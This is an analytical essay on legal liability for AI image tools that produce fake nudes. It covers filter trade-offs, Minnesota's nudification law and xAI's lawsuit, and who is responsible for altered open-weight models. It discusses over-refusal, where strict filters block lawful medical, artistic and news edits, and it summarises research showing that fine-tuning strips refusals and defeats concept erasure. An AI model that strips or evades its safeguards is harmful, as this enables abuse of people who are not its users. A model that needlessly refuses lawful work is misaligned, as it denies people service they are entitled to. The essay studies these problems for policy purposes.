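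The most important difference is that misuse of an image editor mainly hurts someone other than the user. A child who opens a bottle is the one poisoned, and the parents who bought it badly want the cap to work. People who defeat an abuse-deterrent pill mostly endanger themselves. In the opening case, the man loses nothing if the filter fails, and may even prefer an app with a weak one. The colleague who is harmed isn't a customer, so she can't reward a careful provider by choosing its product. Ordinary buyers put some pressure on manufacturers to make bottles and tyres safe, but almost nobody who uses an image editor is paying for her protection.

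## The costs of strict filtering duties for lawful uses and open models

A provider that risks a penalty for every fake nude its model generates, but not for refusing lawful edits, will make its filter stricter, and most of the people it then refuses will have done nothing wrong.

Suppose an image service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10,000 are abusive. A filter that catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones lets 500 abusive requests through and blocks 99,900 lawful ones. Only about 9% of the 109,400 requests it blocks are abusive. Because lawful requests outnumber abusive ones by 999 to one, even a 1% error rate blocks more lawful requests than there are abusive requests in total.

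The provider can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it. The settings below are invented.

| Setting | Abuse caught | Lawful requests blocked | Abusive requests let through a day | Lawful requests stopped a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 0.1% | 2,000 | 9,990 |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 500 | 99,900 |
| Strict | 99% | 3% | 100 | 299,700 |

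Moving the filter from medium to strict prevents 400 abusive pictures a day but blocks another 199,800 lawful requests, or about 500 for each abusive picture prevented. If a fake nude costs its victim $10,000, the stricter setting is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal costs a user less than about $20 on average. Most refusals probably cost much less, because the user rewords the request or does without the edit. For an abuse that causes $100 of harm, the limit would be about 20 cents.

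The arithmetic therefore supports quite strict filters against fake nudes, but the wrongful refusals fall unevenly across users. If 100,000 of the lawful requests involve bare skin for a good reason, and the medium filter blocks 60% of them, they account for 60,000 of the 99,900 wrongful blocks. Everyone else is refused about once in 250 requests and hardly notices, while the service is close to useless for a surgeon planning a breast reconstruction, a painter working from a nude model, a charity teaching men to check for testicular cancer, or a picture editor blurring a victim's body in a news photograph.

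The EU ban leaves many such uses lawful. Recital 12 of the regulation mentions mammograms, anatomical simulations and clothes try-on apps, and it lets doctors in an emergency use images of a patient who can't consent. But these passages only limit what the ban prohibits. A provider can refuse every mammogram without violating the ban, so its lawyers have little reason to allow the hard cases.

### Measured false refusals

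Anthropic has published some of the clearest figures on refusals, for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A redesigned system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused 0.05% of traffic. On 10 million requests a day, the first system would add 38,000 refusals and the second would refuse 5,000 requests. Some of the refusals may have been justified, so the false-positive rates could be lower.

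Requests for pictures of people are harder to sort into harmful and harmless than requests about weapons. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, used 4,600 harmless prompts that sounded harmful and found widespread wrongful refusals across several leading models. It deliberately used prompts likely to confuse a filter, so its results don't measure how often an ordinary customer is refused.

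Figures from real image services are scarce. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) cites xAI's report that it moderated over 10% more image-editing prompts from users in Minnesota after a new state law took effect. That figure doesn't separate lawful edits from abusive ones, so the extra refusals may mostly have stopped fake nudes, which would be a benefit of the law. xAI also had an interest in showing that the law was burdensome.

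### Minnesota's nudification law

The law behind that change, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, took effect on 1 August 2026. It forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program to let a user "nudify" a picture with it, which means altering or generating a realistic image to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original image didn't show. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times their actual losses, including mental anguish, and for punitive damages and legal fees. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

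Minnesota's law makes no exception for safeguards, so a provider that blocks 999 of 1,000 attempts still violates it when one gets through. The 300 fake nudes that probably cost the layered provider nothing under the EU ban could cost it up to $150 million in penalties in Minnesota, not counting victims' lawsuits. A judge could set a lower figure for a careful company because $500,000 is a maximum, but the statute doesn't require it.

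The law also contains no exception for consent. It exempts only tools that require the user's "technical skill", which it defines as a substantial application of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment. The ban therefore covers generating a nude from a typed sentence but not painting one by hand in a photo editor.

Legislators had strong reasons to be strict. Three women testified that a man they had trusted had nudified pictures of them and of dozens of others. One was six months pregnant when she found out, and another missed two months of work. The bill passed 197 to 1.

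### xAI's challenge and the state's reply

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The complaint objects that liability depends only on whether a user manages to make a forbidden image, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports. xAI says it already forbids such images and enforces the rule. It counted 50,000 suspended accounts, 70,000 reports to NCMEC and 244 arrests in 2026.

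The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) used the same numbers against the company, arguing that a company that can count so much abuse knows about it and has failed to stop it. The memorandum didn't deny that the law is strict. Its argument has some merit, but it would apply to any large provider that looks for abuse and reports it honestly.

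The case depends largely on whether the law regulates speech. A state that restricts speech because of its content normally has to show that nothing less restrictive would work as well. Here the state says it regulates a tool's function, as a law might ban lock picks without banning books. xAI can answer that nobody can tell whether a tool is illegal without looking at what its pictures show. Both descriptions are plausible, which is one reason the case is hard to predict.

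The parties also disagreed about several kinds of lawful picture:

- **Consensual images.** The state replied that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That works for couples but not for a patient who wants to see how her body might look after surgery, because nobody can photograph a result that doesn't exist yet.
- **Satire.** xAI gave the example of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The state answered that the law covers only pictures a reasonable person would believe, which excludes parody, and that an artist could still make the picture in Photoshop. A realistic picture can be satirical too, though, and few people have the skill to make one by hand.
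- **Pictures without nudity.** Minnesota's definition of an intimate part includes the groin and inner thigh, so xAI said the law reaches pictures of people in swimwear. The state accepted that it covers turning a fully dressed person into someone in a Speedo, since that person never chose to appear so.

Minnesota's definition covers many of the Grok bikini pictures that the EU ban leaves out, but it also covers more harmless pictures, so the last point is more than a drafting problem.

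xAI argued that the state could rely on laws against sharing such images, including the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act. The state replied that those laws work only after someone has found the picture, and that more than half of victims don't know who made it. It also argued that a woman's dignity is injured when the picture is made, whether or not the man shares it. This seems the state's best argument for regulating providers, although it supports a duty to have good filters just as well as liability for every failure.

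Finally, the state argued that xAI couldn't assert its users' rights because xAI itself bans what the law bans. This is convincing for users like the man in the opening case, but less so for a cartoonist whose lawful request a provider refuses for fear of liability, since the cartoonist may never learn that the law was the reason.

### The rulings so far

Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July and instead set a fast timetable for the preliminary injunction request, with a hearing on 19 August (Frank, 2026). On 18 August, the US Justice Department filed a statement arguing that the Minnesota law goes further than federal law and warning that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The department took no position on the injunction.

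On 4 September Frank refused the preliminary injunction too. xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law, and Frank found that this delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the public interest "steeply" favoured the state. But MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he called the constitutional questions complex and left them for later.

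xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while it considers the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes, so it is a poor guide to whether strict liability for image tools is constitutional. No later ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

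While the law was in force, xAI disabled what it called nudification capability for users in Minnesota. It was also telling the courts that Grok already had "rigorous protections" against such images. Both can be true if the old protections were imperfect and the new ones cruder. Either way, the change suggests that a provider running its own service can do more when a failure becomes expensive. The developer of an open-weight model can't disable a capability in copies that people have already downloaded.

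### Why safeguards don't survive a download

A person who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the developer's filters but not the refusal training, which is part of the weights. However, a little more training can undo the refusals. The developer teaches the model to draw or write from an enormous amount of material, then teaches it to refuse with a small amount of extra training, which leaves the original ability in the weights. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that even further training on harmless examples could unintentionally weaken a language model's refusals.

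Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, for example by repeatedly attacking the model during training so that it learns to resist. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported that safeguards built this way survived hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) then showed that small changes to the attack defeated such defences. The original tests had measured resistance to particular attacks, as a fixed set of jailbreaks does for an online service.

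Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats before training language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of that text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood. The study found no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt.

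That success is hard to repeat for nudity, because a general image model needs pictures of bodies, while it does not need advanced biology. Other researchers have tried to erase concepts from trained image models, but *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) tested several of these methods and recovered the supposedly erased concepts. None of this research gives developers of open image models a safeguard they could rely on against an amateur following a good tutorial.

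### Responsibility for a model altered in an hour

Suppose a developer publishes an image model that refuses to undress real people. An amateur follows a tutorial, spends an hour retraining the model so that it no longer refuses, and uploads the altered version to a model-sharing site. A small business builds an app on that version, and a man uses the app to make a fake nude picture of his colleague. The developer, the amateur, the site and the business could each be responsible, along with the man.

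| Party | What it could have done | Can the colleague expect to recover money from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Filtered the data, tested how easily refusals come off, or not published the weights | Often |
| Amateur | Not removed the safeguards | Rarely, if anonymous |
| Host of the altered model | Removed the file after a report | Often, unless the law protects it |
| App maker | Filtered requests and finished pictures | Only if she can find it and it has money |

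The EU ban covers a general image system only if people can get forbidden pictures from it without "significant technical modification". The regulation doesn't define "significant". If the word refers to effort, retraining a model in an hour with a tutorial is hardly significant, and the original developer needs safeguards that nobody knows how to build. If it refers to how much the model changes, retraining is significant however easy it is, and it doesn't bring the original system under the ban.

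The second reading makes more sense. The first would come close to banning open image models, even though Recital 12 mentions "open-source releases" when it limits the duty to correct misuse, which implies that such models will exist. But the second reading needs an exception when the developer supplies its only filter as a separate program that users can switch off in the settings. Switching it off doesn't modify the model, so the developer should still be responsible.

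The hour an amateur needs to remove a model's safeguards also matters much less than it seems to. If 50,000 people download the altered model, the work comes to less than a tenth of a second each. They modify nothing themselves and receive what is, to them, a new system with no safeguards, so it is reasonable to ask who supplied it.

AlgorithmWatch prefers to hold the person who removed the safeguards liable. This is the fairest of the four answers because the amateur acted deliberately, but it often leaves the colleague with nobody to sue. It can also be too harsh, because a fashion company that retrains a model on its own catalogue might weaken the refusals without knowing it. The law could distinguish the two cases by whether the person advertised the model for nudity or ignored evidence that it made such pictures.

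Holding the original developer fully liable would give the colleague a defendant with money, but the developer can't see what people do with the model or repair their copies. Many developers would stop publishing weights. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers to keep patients' photographs in the building would then have to send them to an online service or do without a model. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann asked EU lawmakers to consider extra protection for open-source providers that take reasonable precautions. They also proposed judging a system partly by its training data, which is sensible because the developer controls that data completely until release.

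A model-sharing site can't examine every file closely, but it can remove files that people report and search for names and descriptions that advertise nudity. Minnesota's nudification law might already cover the site, since it lets users download software that nudifies images. The law's technical-skill exemption probably wouldn't help, because using the finished model takes no skill. The site could still rely on Section 230, which the Minnesota law leaves intact. Removing a model doesn't delete the copies people already have, so a host's duty is most useful in the first days after an upload.

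The app maker is the last company that could stop a harmful image. It doesn't need a tamper-proof model to do so, because it can check each finished image on its own computers, just as a provider that trained its own model can. Under the EU ban, an app that makes nudes on request without adequate safeguards is unlawful wherever its model came from. This rule places no burden on open-model developers, researchers or hospitals. It fails when the app's owner hides abroad or when a user runs the altered model on his own laptop instead.

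In that last case no one else can block the picture, and making the original developer pay wouldn't recall the file. It could only influence the next release. A narrower duty to test models before publishing them would do that with less burden. The developer of an image model would give a few amateurs an hour and the usual tutorials, record what they managed to produce, and compare it with what they could already make using older models. If the new model made fake nudes no easier or more convincing, withholding it would protect almost no one. If it made them much easier, the developer would have to clean the training data further or offer the model only through a service it filters.
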